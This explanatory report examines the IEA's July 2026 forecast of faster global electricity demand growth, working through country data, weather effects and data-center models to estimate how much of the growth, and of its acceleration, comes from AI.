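# The IEA's July 2026 forecast of faster global electricity demand growth, and AI's part in it

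## What the IEA projected in July 2026 and how the forecast is made

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Paris that collects energy statistics, publishes forecasts and advises governments on energy policy. A group of oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, after the first oil shock. It now has 32 member countries, most of them rich, and 13 association countries, including China, India and Indonesia. In July 2026, the agency forecast that the world's electricity use would grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, after growing 3% in 2025. Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026) gives the date of the forecast as 23 July.

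The forecast came while technology companies were building data centers on a very large scale, many of them for artificial intelligence (AI). A data center is a building or campus of servers with its cooling and power equipment. Electricity use at these sites is growing several times faster than the world total, but from a small base, so AI's part in the forecast involves two questions whose answers can differ a great deal. How much of the electricity use that the world adds in a year comes from AI? And how much of the acceleration, meaning the amount by which the increase in 2026 exceeds the increase in 2025, comes from AI?

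### The Mid-Year Update

The IEA publishes a long report on the world's power systems each February and revises the main numbers in July. The July revision, *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), has updated data for 2025 and new forecasts for 2026 and 2027. The February report, *Electricity 2026* (2026), looks ahead to 2030. A team in the agency's electricity division wrote the February report under the analyst Eren Çam, and about forty outside experts from grid operators, utilities, universities and consultancies commented on it. That report presents the views of the IEA's staff, not necessarily those of its member governments.

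Between the IEA's February and July reports, a war in the Middle East cut off much of the liquefied natural gas that passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and gas prices rose sharply in Asia and Europe. The IEA's outlook for electricity demand hardly changed. In February it expected growth to average 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030, and in July it forecast 3.6% for 2026 alone.

The IEA also raised its estimate of world electricity consumption in 2025, from 28,200 terawatt-hours in February to 28,600 in July. The growth rate for 2025 stayed at 3%, so the agency must have raised its 2024 figure by nearly as much. Such revisions are routine in energy statistics, but 400 terawatt-hours is nearly as much as all the world's data centers use in a year, so AI's effect is hard to detect in the global total.

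### Units, and the difference between demand and generation

Electricity demand here means the electricity that households, businesses, factories and vehicles consume in a year, and the IEA uses "demand" and "consumption" interchangeably. It is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to one billion kilowatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate of use at a given moment. A site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year consumes 8.76 TWh. Companies usually announce data centers in gigawatts or megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt), but few sites draw their maximum all year, so converting an announced figure to terawatt-hours requires an assumption about the site's average power use.

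Demand is also smaller than generation, the electricity that power plants produce. The IEA's *Electricity information* (2026), the documentation for its statistical database, sets out the steps from one to the other:

- Gross production is what comes out of the generators.
- Subtracting what the power stations use themselves, for cooling-water pumps, fuel handling, lighting and the like, gives net production.
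- Adding imports, and subtracting exports and the electricity that goes into pumped-storage reservoirs, heat pumps and electric boilers that produce heat for sale, gives the energy supplied.
- Subtracting losses in power lines and transformers gives consumption.

Statisticians then check the result against surveys of users. The two totals should match but in practice differ slightly, so the IEA reports the gap as a "statistical difference".

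The IEA expects output from solar panels to rise by about 600 TWh in 2026. Some of that generation will never reach a customer, so it is not strictly correct to compare it with the growth in consumption and conclude that solar covers a given share.

### The forecast in terawatt-hours

The IEA's press release *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives three growth rates and two totals (28,600 TWh in 2025 and 30,700 TWh in 2027). The yearly additions can be calculated from these figures.

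If consumption grew 3% to 28,600 TWh in 2025, it rose by about 830 TWh from about 27,770 TWh in 2024. Growth of 3.6% in 2026 would add about 1,030 TWh, bringing the total to 29,630 TWh. Growth of 3.8% in 2027 would add about 1,126 TWh, bringing the total to 30,756 TWh.

| Year | Growth | Consumption (TWh) | Added in the year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 28,600 | about 830 |
| 2026 | 3.6% | about 29,630 | about 1,030 |
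| 2027 | 3.8% | 30,700 | about 1,100 |

The calculated total for 2027 is 56 TWh above the published one because the IEA rounds its totals to the nearest hundred. The published starting value of 28,600 TWh could therefore be anything from 28,550 to 28,650. If it were 28,590, for example, the published growth rates would give 30,745 TWh in 2027, which rounds to the published 30,700. For the same reason, the addition in 2027 is best given as about 1,100 TWh, midway between the 1,126 implied by the growth rate and the 1,070 found by working back from the published total.

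The 1,030 TWh that the world is expected to add to its annual electricity use in 2026 is equivalent to an average draw of about 118 gigawatts. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, a topic page on its website, puts traditional data centers at 10 to 25 megawatts and the largest AI centers at more than 100. It would take nearly 1,200 sites of 100 megawatts, running at full power all year, to use as much electricity as that increase.

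The acceleration in demand is much smaller than the growth itself. The world is forecast to add roughly 200 TWh more in 2026 than it added in 2025, and perhaps 70 to 100 TWh more in 2027 than in 2026. About 25 TWh of the extra 200 TWh in 2026 would have come from steady 3% growth on a larger base. The remaining 170 TWh or so comes from the higher growth rate.

Because the speed-up is a difference between two large numbers, rounding affects it more. The IEA gives its other world growth rates to one decimal place, so "3%" for 2025 probably means 3.0%, which would put the speed-up in 2026 between 170 and 225 TWh. If the IEA had rounded to the whole percent, demand growth in 2025 could be from 700 to 970 TWh, and the range for the speed-up would be correspondingly wider.

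### How the IEA builds a short-term forecast

*Electricity 2026* has no chapter on method, so readers have to piece the procedure together from the agency's notes, its definitions and the reasons it gives for individual countries. Four elements stand out.

The forecast starts from national statistics, which governments report in questionnaires, and the IEA estimates what is missing. Because this takes time, the April 2026 edition of the database has complete world data only up to 2023, according to the IEA's documentation. For 2024, most countries had sent a shorter questionnaire with totals for production, supply and demand. The 2025 figure in the July 2026 forecast must therefore rely on more recent but less complete reporting, and part of it is an estimate. The IEA has no individual data for some small economies, such as Chad and Somalia, so it estimates a combined figure for them, but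 these economies hardly affect the world total.

The database divides final consumption into industry, transport, households, commercial and public services, agriculture, fishing and a remainder, with no separate category for data centers. It counts telecommunications, programming and information services in the commercial category, together with shops, hotels, schools and hospitals. Figures for the electricity used by the world's data centers, and for AI's share of it, therefore have to come from separate models.

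The forecast also depends on economic growth, which the IEA takes from the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. In the demand chapter of its February report, *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA expects Indian electricity demand to rise 6.4% a year to 2030, in line with the Fund's forecasts. It expects the European Union to add roughly 300 TWh of demand by 2030, about 50 TWh of which depends on its assumption that industry will recover at a moderate pace.

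Economic growth used to explain most of a forecast of electricity demand, because for three decades electricity use outpaced the world economy by a clear margin only around economic shocks. The IEA now expects electricity use to grow faster than the economy in every year to 2030. Economic growth alone cannot account for that, so the difference has to come from particular uses, namely more air conditioners, electric vehicles, heat pumps and servers.

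The forecast also draws on these sector trends. The IEA expects buildings, a category that includes data centers, to account for 49% of the growth in world demand between 2025 and 2030. Cooling, data centers and heat pumps together make up almost half of that, which works out to a little under a quarter of world growth, so the share from data centers alone is smaller still. Transport accounts for a little more than a tenth of world growth. Most of the rest comes from industry and from other uses in homes, shops and offices.

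The IEA is less explicit about weather than about the other inputs to its forecast. Forecasters commonly assume normal weather, meaning temperatures and rainfall close to a long-run average, because nobody can predict next year's heat waves. The IEA does not state this assumption in its discussion of demand, but its reasoning is consistent with it. In the executive summary of its *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), the agency expects Indian demand to rebound after an early monsoon held it down in 2025, which amounts to assuming that the monsoon will not come early again. It also says that a stronger-than-expected El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that raises temperatures in many regions, could push demand above the forecast.

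The weather assumption can apply to only part of 2026, because half the year had passed by July. The agency cites a cold first quarter and summer heat waves among its reasons for growth in the European Union. The 2026 figure therefore reflects both actual and assumed weather, while the 2027 figure is entirely a forecast.

The IEA attributes the 4.4% growth in 2024 partly to intense heat, and the slower 3% growth in 2025 partly to milder weather and weak industry. If a forecast starts from a year when mild weather held down demand and assumes normal weather the next year, it will show some acceleration even if nothing else changes.

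The IEA gives its headline figures as single numbers, without a range of error, and describes the risks in words. More fighting in the Middle East or wider geopolitical tension could weaken the world economy and lower electricity demand, while El Niño could raise demand.

### Forecasts and scenarios

The IEA is better known for its annual *World Energy Outlook*, which presents scenarios rather than forecasts. A forecast states what its makers expect to happen, while a scenario shows what would follow from stated assumptions, usually about government policy, whether or not its makers think that outcome the most likely. The Current Policies Scenario in the 2025 edition, for instance, starts from the policies and regulations already in place. Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025) reported that world power demand rises by about 40% to 2035 in two of that edition's scenarios and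 by more than 50% in another. These figures differ because the scenarios' assumptions differ, so the gap between them doesn't measure how uncertain the agency is about the future.

Readers often confuse scenarios with predictions. The International Institute of Refrigeration writes in its *World Energy Outlook 2025* that the IEA "predicts" a 40% rise in peak electricity demand, then a few lines later calls the scenarios behind such numbers explorative.

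Unlike the July forecast for 2026 and 2027, the IEA's longer-range figures for data centers are conditional on the scenario assumed. Its base case has their consumption more than doubling to around 950 TWh by 2030, while alternative cases cover faster or slower adoption of AI, gains in efficiency, and bottlenecks in energy supply. The IEA says it uses several cases because both current and future consumption are uncertain.

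### What the IEA says about AI

In its July press release, the IEA attributes the growth in demand to industry, appliances, cooling, electric vehicles and data centers, without saying how much each contributes. The executive summary has almost the same list, with heat pumps added, and neither text mentions AI.

Among the largest economies, the IEA cites data centers as a source of electricity demand growth only for the United States, where it ranks them ahead of air conditioning and industry. For China, which accounts for about half of the growth in world demand, it cites manufacturing and electric vehicle charging.

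The IEA mentioned AI more readily in February. Its press release, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), lists "the expansion of data centres and AI" as one driver alongside industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning. *Electricity 2026* mentions AI mainly to explain why demand is rising again, after fifteen flat years, in advanced economies, which account for only about a fifth of global growth. The report's strongest claim is about the United States, where the IEA expects demand to rise by about 420 TWh by 2030, with data centers providing about half of the increase. That half, about 210 TWh, is about 4% of the 5,400 TWh by which the IEA expects global demand to grow over the same five years.

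The IEA writes on its topic page that AI has been "driving a surge in electricity demand from data centres around the world". This is the agency's closest wording to a more dramatic claim also in circulation, that AI is driving an unprecedented surge in data-center demand. The IEA's sentence is only about data centers, which used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and it does not refer to the July forecast.

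The IEA's figures support the word "surge". *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), a news release the agency published in April 2026, reports that data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total demand grew 3%. Consumption rose even faster at AI-focused data centers, which are built mainly to train or run AI models on specialized chips. The release uses the word "unprecedented" to describe efficiency, stating that the electricity needed for a single AI task is falling at a rate "unprecedented in energy history". The popular version seems to have combined the two words. The 17% also covers more than AI, since data centers store files, stream video and process payments too.

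### Contribution to growth and contribution to the speed-up

A sector's contribution to growth is its own yearly increase in TWh divided by the total increase. Its contribution to the speed-up compares two years: how much more the sector adds this year than it added last year, divided by the same difference for the total. Written out, with A for the amount added in a year:

- contribution to growth = A(sector, this year) ÷ A(total, this year)
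- contribution to the speed-up = [A(sector, this year) − A(sector, last year)] ÷ [A(total, this year) − A(total, last year)]

An invented country shows how far the two can diverge. It uses 1,000 TWh at the start, of which data centers take only 20.

| Sector | Use at the start (TWh) | Added in year 1 | Added in year 2 | Contribution to growth in year 2 | Contribution to the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
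| Data centers | 20 | 5 | 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Factories | 480 | 15 | 17 | 42.5% | 20% |
| Homes and offices | 500 | 10 | 18 | 45% | 80% |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

Total demand grows 3% in the first year and 3.9% in the second. Data centers are by far the fastest-growing sector, at 25% and then 20%, and they account for an eighth of the growth in the second year. They contribute nothing to the acceleration, because they add the same 5 TWh in both years. Most of the acceleration comes from homes and offices, where a cool summer reduced air conditioning use in the first year and an ordinary summer followed.

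A sector's share of the speed-up can also be larger than its share of growth. Suppose data centers add 2 TWh in the first year and 7 TWh in the second, while the totals stay as they are. They then account for 17.5% of growth in the second year but half of the speed-up, 5 TWh out of 10. A sector that adds less than it did the year before makes a negative contribution to the speed-up, and another sector's contribution can then exceed 100%.

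A sector's high growth rate therefore doesn't show how much it contributes to global demand growth or to the acceleration of that growth. Calculating the first requires the sector's increase in TWh, and calculating the second requires that increase for two successive years. In the July forecast, global demand rises by about 200 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025. For data centers to account for all of that difference, their own yearly increase would have to be about 200 TWh larger in 2026 than in 2025, which is more than two-fifths of all the electricity they used in 2025.

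## Recorded electricity use by country, sector and weather

### How countries record electricity use

Nearly every customer on a public grid has a meter, but utilities read the meters on different days and send their totals to the national statistics office weeks or months later. Grid operators can produce daily totals sooner by adding up their own readings of the power flowing into their networks. They measure this continuously because supply must always match demand.

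In India such totals appear almost at once. Business Standard's *Coal-fired power generation rises for eighth month in November* (2026), published on 1 December, reported a Reuters calculation from the grid operator's daily data that coal plants generated 11.2% more in November than a year earlier. Business Standard's *India's power consumption rises 11% to 136.54 billion units in November* (2026), published the same day, gave the country's total for the month. (A "unit" in India is a kilowatt-hour, so a billion units is 1 TWh.) Because nobody can read every household's meter overnight, this total must measure electricity sent out toward customers, including what the local wires lose on the way.

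China publishes its figures about three weeks after the month ends and gives more detail. The National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), issued on 23 November, reports consumption of 871 TWh in October and 8,944 TWh from January to October, 3.7% more than in the same months of 2025. It breaks the total down into farming, industry (including construction), services and households. Transmission-line readings cannot provide this breakdown because they do not identify the customers.

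The official Chinese total is also larger than the IEA's. The ten-month figure implies about 8,625 TWh for the same months of 2025, or roughly 10,350 TWh a year at that pace, while the IEA's full-year figure for 2025 is a little over 9,500 TWh. The Chinese total is probably larger because it includes line losses and the power stations' own use, which the IEA subtracts. The two sources are roughly comparable for growth rates but not for levels.

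Grid data also miss electricity that never crosses the public grid. India has 112 coal-fired stations of 50 megawatts or more that companies built to supply their own factories, according to Das's *Unusual peak* (2026). Statisticians later revise the totals to add this output, using questionnaires.

Those revisions can be large compared with the yearly growth in data centers' electricity use. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2025* (July 2025) put growth in US electricity demand in 2024 at 2.1%, and by February 2026 the agency had raised that figure to 2.8%. The difference is nearly 30 TWh, while data centers worldwide added about 70 TWh of demand in 2025. The IEA made smaller revisions between its February and July 2026 reports, raising China's growth in 2025 from 5.1% to 5.2% and India's from 1.4% to 1.6%.

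### Growth by country in 2025 and 2026

Converting growth rates into terawatt-hours requires each economy's consumption in 2025, which the IEA gives directly only for China. India's can be calculated from the agency's expectation that the country will add 570 TWh by 2030 as its consumption grows 6.4% a year. Five years at that rate would raise consumption by 36.4%, so the 2025 figure must be about 1,570 TWh. The same calculation for the United States, with 420 TWh added at slightly under 2% a year, gives roughly 4,250 TWh. The European Union uses about 2,600 TWh.

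The forecasts for 2026 and the revised 2025 rates for China and India come from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, the executive summary of the July report. It forecasts 2026 growth of 2% in the European Union and "close to 2%" in the United States. IWR Online's *IEA Mid-Year Analysis 2026* (2026), a trade-press article on the same report, gives more precise figures of 2.1% and 1.8%. For 2025, the February report gives growth of 0.9% in the European Union and 2.1% in the United States.

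The additions and shares below are calculated from those rates. They are not the IEA's own numbers.

| Economy | Use in 2025 (TWh) | Growth, 2025 → 2026 | Added, 2025 → 2026 (TWh) | Change in the addition (TWh) | Share of world growth in 2026 | Share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9,500 | 5.2% → 5.5% | 470 → 523 | +53 | 51% | 27% |
| India | 1,570 | 1.6% → 7% | 25 → 110 | +85 | 11% | 43% |
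| European Union | 2,600 | 0.9% → 2.1% | 23 → 55 | +31 | 5% | 16% |
| United States | 4,250 | 2.1% → 1.8% | 87 → 77 | −11 | 7% | −6% |
| Rest of the world | 10,680 | 2.2% → 2.5% | 228 → 266 | +38 | 26% | 19% |
| World | 28,600 | 3% → 3.6% | 833 → 1,030 | +197 | 100% | 100% |

China accounts for half of the growth in 2026 but only about a quarter of the speed-up, because its electricity use was already growing by 470 TWh in 2025. India uses a sixth as much electricity as China but contributes more to the speed-up, because its growth rate rises from almost zero to 7%. Together, the two countries account for about 138 TWh, or 70%, of the 197 TWh speed-up. Using the slightly lower February rates for 2025, their share would be 76%.

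These estimates have a wide margin of error because the published growth rates are rounded. China's part of the speed-up could be anything from 44 to 62 TWh, and India's could be from 77 to 94 TWh if the IEA rounded its 7% to a whole number. The world's speed-up is between about 170 and 225 TWh. If all the errors pushed the two countries' share in the same direction, it could be as low as 54% or as high as 92%, but a figure near the middle is much more likely. Errors in the 2025 consumption figures matter less. Raising China's by 4%, for example, would add only 2 TWh to its part of the speed-up.

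The United States is the only one of these economies where the IEA names data centers first among the causes of growth. On these figures, it adds slightly less electricity demand in 2026 than in 2025, so faster growth in total American demand does not explain the speed-up in the IEA's forecast for the world. American data centers may still be adding more each year, since a fall in other uses could hide the increase. The winter of 2025 was cold in the United States, with nearly 10% more need for heating than the year before, and a return to ordinary winter weather would reduce the growth from heating.

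### Why demand grew slowly in 2025

India's electricity use had risen more than 6% a year for four years and was still rising at 5.8% in the first four months of 2025. Then the monsoon arrived early, in May. People used air conditioners less in the cooler weather, and farmers needed to pump less water onto their fields because of the heavier rain.

Analysts measure the need for cooling in cooling degree days, which record how far and how long temperatures stay above a threshold. With a threshold of 24°C, a day that averages 30°C counts as six cooling degree days. According to the February report, India had over 7% fewer cooling degree days in 2025 than in 2024, with a drop of 12% in June. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, a review of 2025, gives a fall of around 10% for the year. In its mid-year report of 2025, the agency attributed India's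 weak electricity demand in the first half of the year to both the cooler summer and the effect of global economic uncertainty on industry.

Growth in China's industrial electricity use slowed from 6.0% in 2023 and 5.1% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025. The IEA attributes the slowdown to trade barriers, an uncertain world economy and weak demand at home. But electricity use in China's buildings and transport kept growing strongly. In Southeast Asia, growth in electricity use slowed more sharply, from 8.6% in 2024 to about 3% in 2025, as milder weather followed a very hot year.

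The IEA expected China's electricity demand to grow faster in 2026 because of manufacturing and electric vehicle charging. Official figures for January to October are consistent with both, though the improvement in industry is slight. Electricity use in industry and construction grew 3.9% from a year earlier, 0.2 percentage points faster than in the same months of 2025. Use in high-technology and equipment manufacturing grew 8.5%, but the most energy-intensive industries lowered the overall growth rate. In October, the four largest of these industries used 0.8% less electricity than a year earlier.

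Vehicle charging and battery-swapping services grew much faster, using 150 TWh in the ten months, up 56%, or about 54 TWh. People's Daily Online's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) reports that electric and other new-energy vehicles made up 64% of new car sales in October. The IEA put the growth of public charging at 50% in the first half of 2025. If all charging grew at that rate, its ten-month increase went from about 32 TWh in 2025 to 54 TWh in 2026. That extra 22 TWh in China would equal about a tenth of the speed-up that the IEA forecast for the whole world.

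In the European Union, growth in electricity demand in 2026 reflects continuing electrification and the weather, and part of it is a recovery from earlier declines. Industrial demand fell about 6% in both 2022 and 2023, and the IEA does not expect the bloc's total demand to return to its 2021 level before 2028.

### How a mild year raises the next year's growth rate

Suppose that electricity use grows 5% a year in ordinary weather, and that one mild summer lowers that year's use by 2%. Growth in the mild year is 2.9% (1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029). The next year it is 7.1% (1.05 ÷ 0.98 = 1.071), because use grows by its normal 5% and also recovers the 2% it lost. The growth rate rises by more than four percentage points solely because of the weather in one summer. In general, if g is the ordinary growth rate and w is the fraction of use lost to the weather, growth is about g − w in the mild year and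 about g + w in the next.

India's figures resemble this example. Its consumption grows by 1.6% in 2025 and 7% in 2026, from about 1,545 TWh in 2024 to 1,680 TWh in 2026. Steady growth of 4.3% a year would have reached the same level, adding 66 TWh in 2025 and 69 TWh in 2026. World growth would then have been about 3.15% in 2025 and 3.45% in 2026, instead of 3% and 3.6%, and the amount of demand added worldwide would have risen by about 115 TWh from one year to the next, instead of 197 TWh. So roughly two-fifths of the forecast acceleration comes from India's uneven growth over the two years, whatever caused the slow growth in 2025.

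The IEA's 7% forecast for India is not especially high either, since the agency assumed only a partial recovery. If India had kept up the 5.8% growth of early 2025 for two full years, it would have used about 1,730 TWh in 2026, some 50 TWh more than the IEA forecast.

The weather's share of the dip is harder to estimate. In recent years, hot weather has accounted for about 15% of India's electricity demand in June. If air conditioning use falls in proportion to cooling degree days, a 12% drop in cooling degree days lowers June demand by a little under 2%. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Power Consumption Rises 11.62% to 166.46 Billion Units in June* (2026) implies that the country used about 149 TWh in June 2025, so the loss would be less than 3 TWh. June was especially mild, and a few such months cannot alone explain why India's growth in 2025 fell 41 TWh short of the steady path. Less pumping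 on farms and weaker industry must explain much of the rest.

The IEA's global estimate is consistent with this. Its review of 2025 says that mild weather in places such as India and Southeast Asia reduced the need for cooling, but colder winters elsewhere increased the use of electricity for heating. The net effect on demand in buildings was less than 10 TWh, while total demand grew by about 800 TWh. This fits poorly with *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the executive summary of the IEA's February report, which attributes electricity demand growing slightly more slowly than the economy in 2025 to the weather. The estimate covers only heating and cooling in buildings, not irrigation, so the total effect may have been larger. Even so, it suggests that mild weather in 2025 reduced demand substantially in India but only slightly worldwide.

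A hot year raises its own growth rate and lowers the next year's. Growth in 2025 was measured against 2024, which was exceptionally hot and also a strong year for industry. World demand grew 4.4% in 2024, or about 1,170 TWh on the revised totals. The IEA forecasts additions of 1,030 TWh in 2026 and about 1,100 TWh in 2027, which would be faster growth than in 2025 but slower than in 2024.

Monthly figures show the effect of the base year more clearly. In October 2025, a wide area of eastern and central China had abnormally hot weather. Household electricity use rose 23.9% from a year earlier, and the country's total rose 10.4%, the highest rate of any month that year. October 2026 had no such heat, so household use fell 6.4% and the total grew only 1.6%. The National Energy Administration therefore also compares October 2026 with October 2024, which gives average annual growth of about 6%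 in the total and 7.7% in household use.

### Growth by sector

Buildings accounted for nearly 45% of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, more than any other sector, according to the IEA's review of the year. Industry came next. Transport contributed just over 10%, up from an average of 4% over the previous decade.

In its February report, the IEA expects much the same mix through 2030. The report's percentages imply that buildings will account for about 2,650 TWh of the projected 5,400 TWh increase in world demand, with almost half of that for air conditioning, data centers and heat pumps. Transport will add more than 540 TWh. Most of the remaining 2,200 TWh or so will come from industry, where the IEA expects light industries in particular to grow faster than in the past decade.

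The IEA counts data centers as buildings, so when buildings account for a large share of growth in electricity demand, the cause can be a data center boom in one country and rising incomes in another. In the United States, buildings accounted for 80% of demand growth in 2025. Data centers alone accounted for around half of the country's total increase, and therefore for most of the growth from buildings. In India, buildings accounted for half of the growth from 2021 to 2025, and about a third of that came from cooling homes, shops and offices.

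The drivers of growth to 2030 also differ from one economy to another:

- In China, which the IEA expects to add about 2,600 TWh, industry was responsible for half of the growth over the past five years, and the agency expects recent trends to continue.
- In India, industry accounts for a third of the expected 570 TWh and cooling for over a fifth. Farming and transport together contribute roughly another fifth.
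- In the European Union, transport adds more than 100 TWh out of about 300, and industry around 50. Buildings contribute the largest part, mostly through cooling, heat pumps and growth in the commercial sector, with a sizeable share from data centers.

Air conditioning is both a long-term source of growth in electricity demand and the main way hot weather affects it. The IEA's *Cooling a hotter world* (Dou, Nordin Furdos and Voswinkel, 2026) estimates that cooling uses about 2,900 TWh a year worldwide, 50% more than in 2015. Its use grew by an average of nearly 100 TWh a year, accounting for 14% of all growth in electricity demand over the period. The total excludes data center cooling, which the paper estimates at 80 TWh in 2025, so it includes none of the electricity used in computing.

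Air conditioning use could still grow substantially. More than 80% of the world's people live where they need cooling for at least part of the year, but only about 40% have access to it. Nearly 90% of households in Japan and the United States own an air conditioner. Ownership is far lower in India and Southeast Asia, where incomes are rising and summers are hotter.

### El Niño and the weather of 2026

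El Niño, which the IEA named in July as a risk to its forecast, can raise electricity demand in two ways. During a heat wave, people who own air conditioners use them more. Others buy their first one and keep using it in later summers, so part of the extra demand lasts after the weather returns to normal. Manufacturers shipped about 200 million air conditioners in 2024, a hot year. Dou and colleagues report that shipments to Africa and Latin America grew by at least 40% that year, and those to Europe, India, the Middle East and the United States by roughly a tenth.

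Dou and colleagues modelled a strong El Niño in 2026–27 and similar weather every three years after that. By 2035, the world would use about 700 TWh more for cooling than in their main projection, in which cooling demand already grows by 1,600 TWh. More than 60% of the extra 700 TWh comes from additional air conditioners and the rest from heavier use of existing ones. Dou and colleagues call these assumptions highly uncertain, and the 2035 result is not an estimate of how much demand a single El Niño would add in 2026. As a simple illustration of scale, if the world used 5% more electricity for cooling, demand would rise by about 145 TWh, nearly three-quarters of the speed-up that the IEA forecast for the year.

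Some governments were trying to limit air conditioning at the same time, because the war in the Middle East had made gas scarce and expensive. Since March 2026, Bangladesh, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and several other Asian countries have set minimum temperatures of 24°C to 26°C for air-conditioned offices.

The El Niño of 2026 was one of the strongest on record. The UN World Meteorological Organization's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) says conditions strengthened steadily from the spring and reached "exceptional intensity" between August and October. The US Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) reported on 12 November that the sea surface in the part of the central Pacific used to gauge El Niño was 2.5°C warmer than normal. Its forecasters gave a roughly 60% chance that the event would become the strongest since 1950.

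India's electricity demand rose faster than expected. Business Standard's *India's power demand growth to average 8.5% in FY27, says ICRA report* (2026) puts growth from April to October at 11.7% compared with the same months of 2025. Part of that growth reflects low demand in 2025. Demand in June, for example, was 11.6% higher than in June 2025, when the weather was unusually mild. ICRA, an Indian credit rating agency, forecasts average growth of 8.5% for the fiscal year that ends in March 2027.

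But the base cannot explain all of the growth, because growth stayed just as high after the summer. Demand was up 11.3% in September, when Indian electricity use normally falls from its summer peak. On 10 September the country drew 269 GW, only 1 GW below the year's peak in May. Das notes that most states were cooler than in April to June, and attributes the demand to humidity, which keeps people using air conditioners, and to weak monsoon rains, which made farmers pump more water. In November, ICRA cited above-normal temperatures along with festivals, industry and farming.

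In China, the weather had the opposite effect. Yicai Global's *China's Household Electricity Use Falls 6.4% in October* reports that household use fell for five months in a row, mainly because the weather was milder and use in 2025 had been high. Wu Liqiang of the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, linked October's weather to El Niño in an interview for *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%* (Zhou, 2026). Wu said the north had been cold and the south hot in October 2025, while in October 2026 the north was warm and the south cool. Both changes reduce electricity use, for heating in the north and for cooling in the south.

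The effect on China's total electricity use was considerable. National Business Daily's *2026年1—10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) reports growth of 5.3% in the first half of 2026 and 3.7% over the first ten months, which implies an average of less than 2% from July to October. Households used 0.8% less electricity in the ten months than a year earlier. Had their use grown 4.9%, as it did in the first half of 2025, it would have been nearly 80 TWh higher. El Niño does not explain all of that gap, since the heat of late 2025 raised the base for comparison and would have lowered the growth rate anyway. The IEA warned that a strong El Niño could add to world demand but did not mention that it could reduce demand in China, which uses more electricity than any other country.

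A warm winter may lower electricity demand in both countries. India's weather service expects higher-than-normal minimum temperatures from December to February, which would reduce the use of electric heaters. In China, analysts at a research institute of State Grid, the country's main grid company, also expect a warm winter, and they think household use could fall for 2026 as a whole. They attribute this to the weather and expect household demand to resume its fast growth afterwards.

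### What recorded totals cannot show

None of these records can show how much electricity AI uses. Meters measure how much each customer takes from the grid, and statisticians then assign the customer to an industry. Most countries, like the IEA's database, have no category for data centers. Electricity used because of AI outside data centers is even harder to trace. For example, the IEA names semiconductor factories as a growing source of demand in the United States, but their electricity use counts as industrial whether the chips go into AI servers or cars.

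China's National Energy Administration reports a category called internet data services, which used 89 TWh of electricity from January to October 2026, 41% more than a year earlier. That increase of about 26 TWh was 8% of the 319 TWh rise in the country's total electricity use. Electricity use for vehicle charging rose by twice as much as use for internet data services.

The share depends heavily on the period chosen. The China Electricity Council calculated that internet data services accounted for 18.9% of the country's growth in electricity use in October alone, and vehicle charging for 51.2%. Neither grew much faster that month than over the ten months as a whole. Their shares were high because household use fell, which reduced the total increase to about 14 TWh. A month of mild weather can therefore make data centers look far more important to growth than they are over a year.

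The category is also an imperfect measure of data centers, and a worse one of AI. It groups customers by their line of business, so a server room that a bank or a carmaker runs for itself would normally count under finance or manufacturing, and it does not separate AI from other computing. It does set a rough limit on the sector's contribution to any acceleration in China. Unless the sector's electricity use fell in 2025, its increase in the first ten months of 2026 was at most 26 TWh larger than its increase in the same months of 2025. If its use was already growing in 2025, the difference was less than 26 TWh.

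## Model estimates of data-center electricity use

### Why researchers rely on models

Data-center operators rarely publish their electricity meter readings, and most official statistics don't separate data centers from other businesses. Researchers therefore use models to estimate data centers' total electricity use.

The largest operators do report company-wide figures. The IEA's special report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) puts the combined electricity use of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than the year before. That is only about a quarter of the agency's estimate for all data centers. The companies' 2025 figures were not yet available in April, and the IEA had to estimate Amazon's consumption from data on water use.

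In CleanTechnica's *Data Center Server Energy Use Grows Across The Commercial Building Stock* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration describes changes to its long-term outlook. The agency now lists the electricity used by data-center servers separately from that used by other business computing. It estimates the servers' use with its model of commercial buildings rather than from meter readings.

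### How a bottom-up model works

A bottom-up model starts with the equipment in use and multiplies it by the power each piece draws and the hours it runs. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, set out the equations of one such model. They work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, and describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with theirs. In words, the calculation runs as follows:

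- servers in use = servers in use last year + new shipments − retirements
- average power of a server = utilization × active power + (1 − utilization) × idle power
- electricity for computing = servers in use × average power × 8,760 hours, added up over all types of equipment
- electricity for the whole site = electricity for computing × power usage effectiveness

Shipment figures come from market research firms, mainly IDC and Omdia. Their analysts estimate chipmakers' revenue and divide it by average prices to get the number of chips, which is hard to do for the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. IDC's recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than its earlier ones. Its revenue forecasts have risen over the same period because buyers are moving to fewer but more powerful and expensive chips. According to these data, US data centers had 30.9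 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million contained AI chips.

The estimates also depend on how long servers last. Smith and colleagues assume five years for servers with AI chips. Some industry experts report lifetimes of one to three years, while other AI chips are still running after eight.

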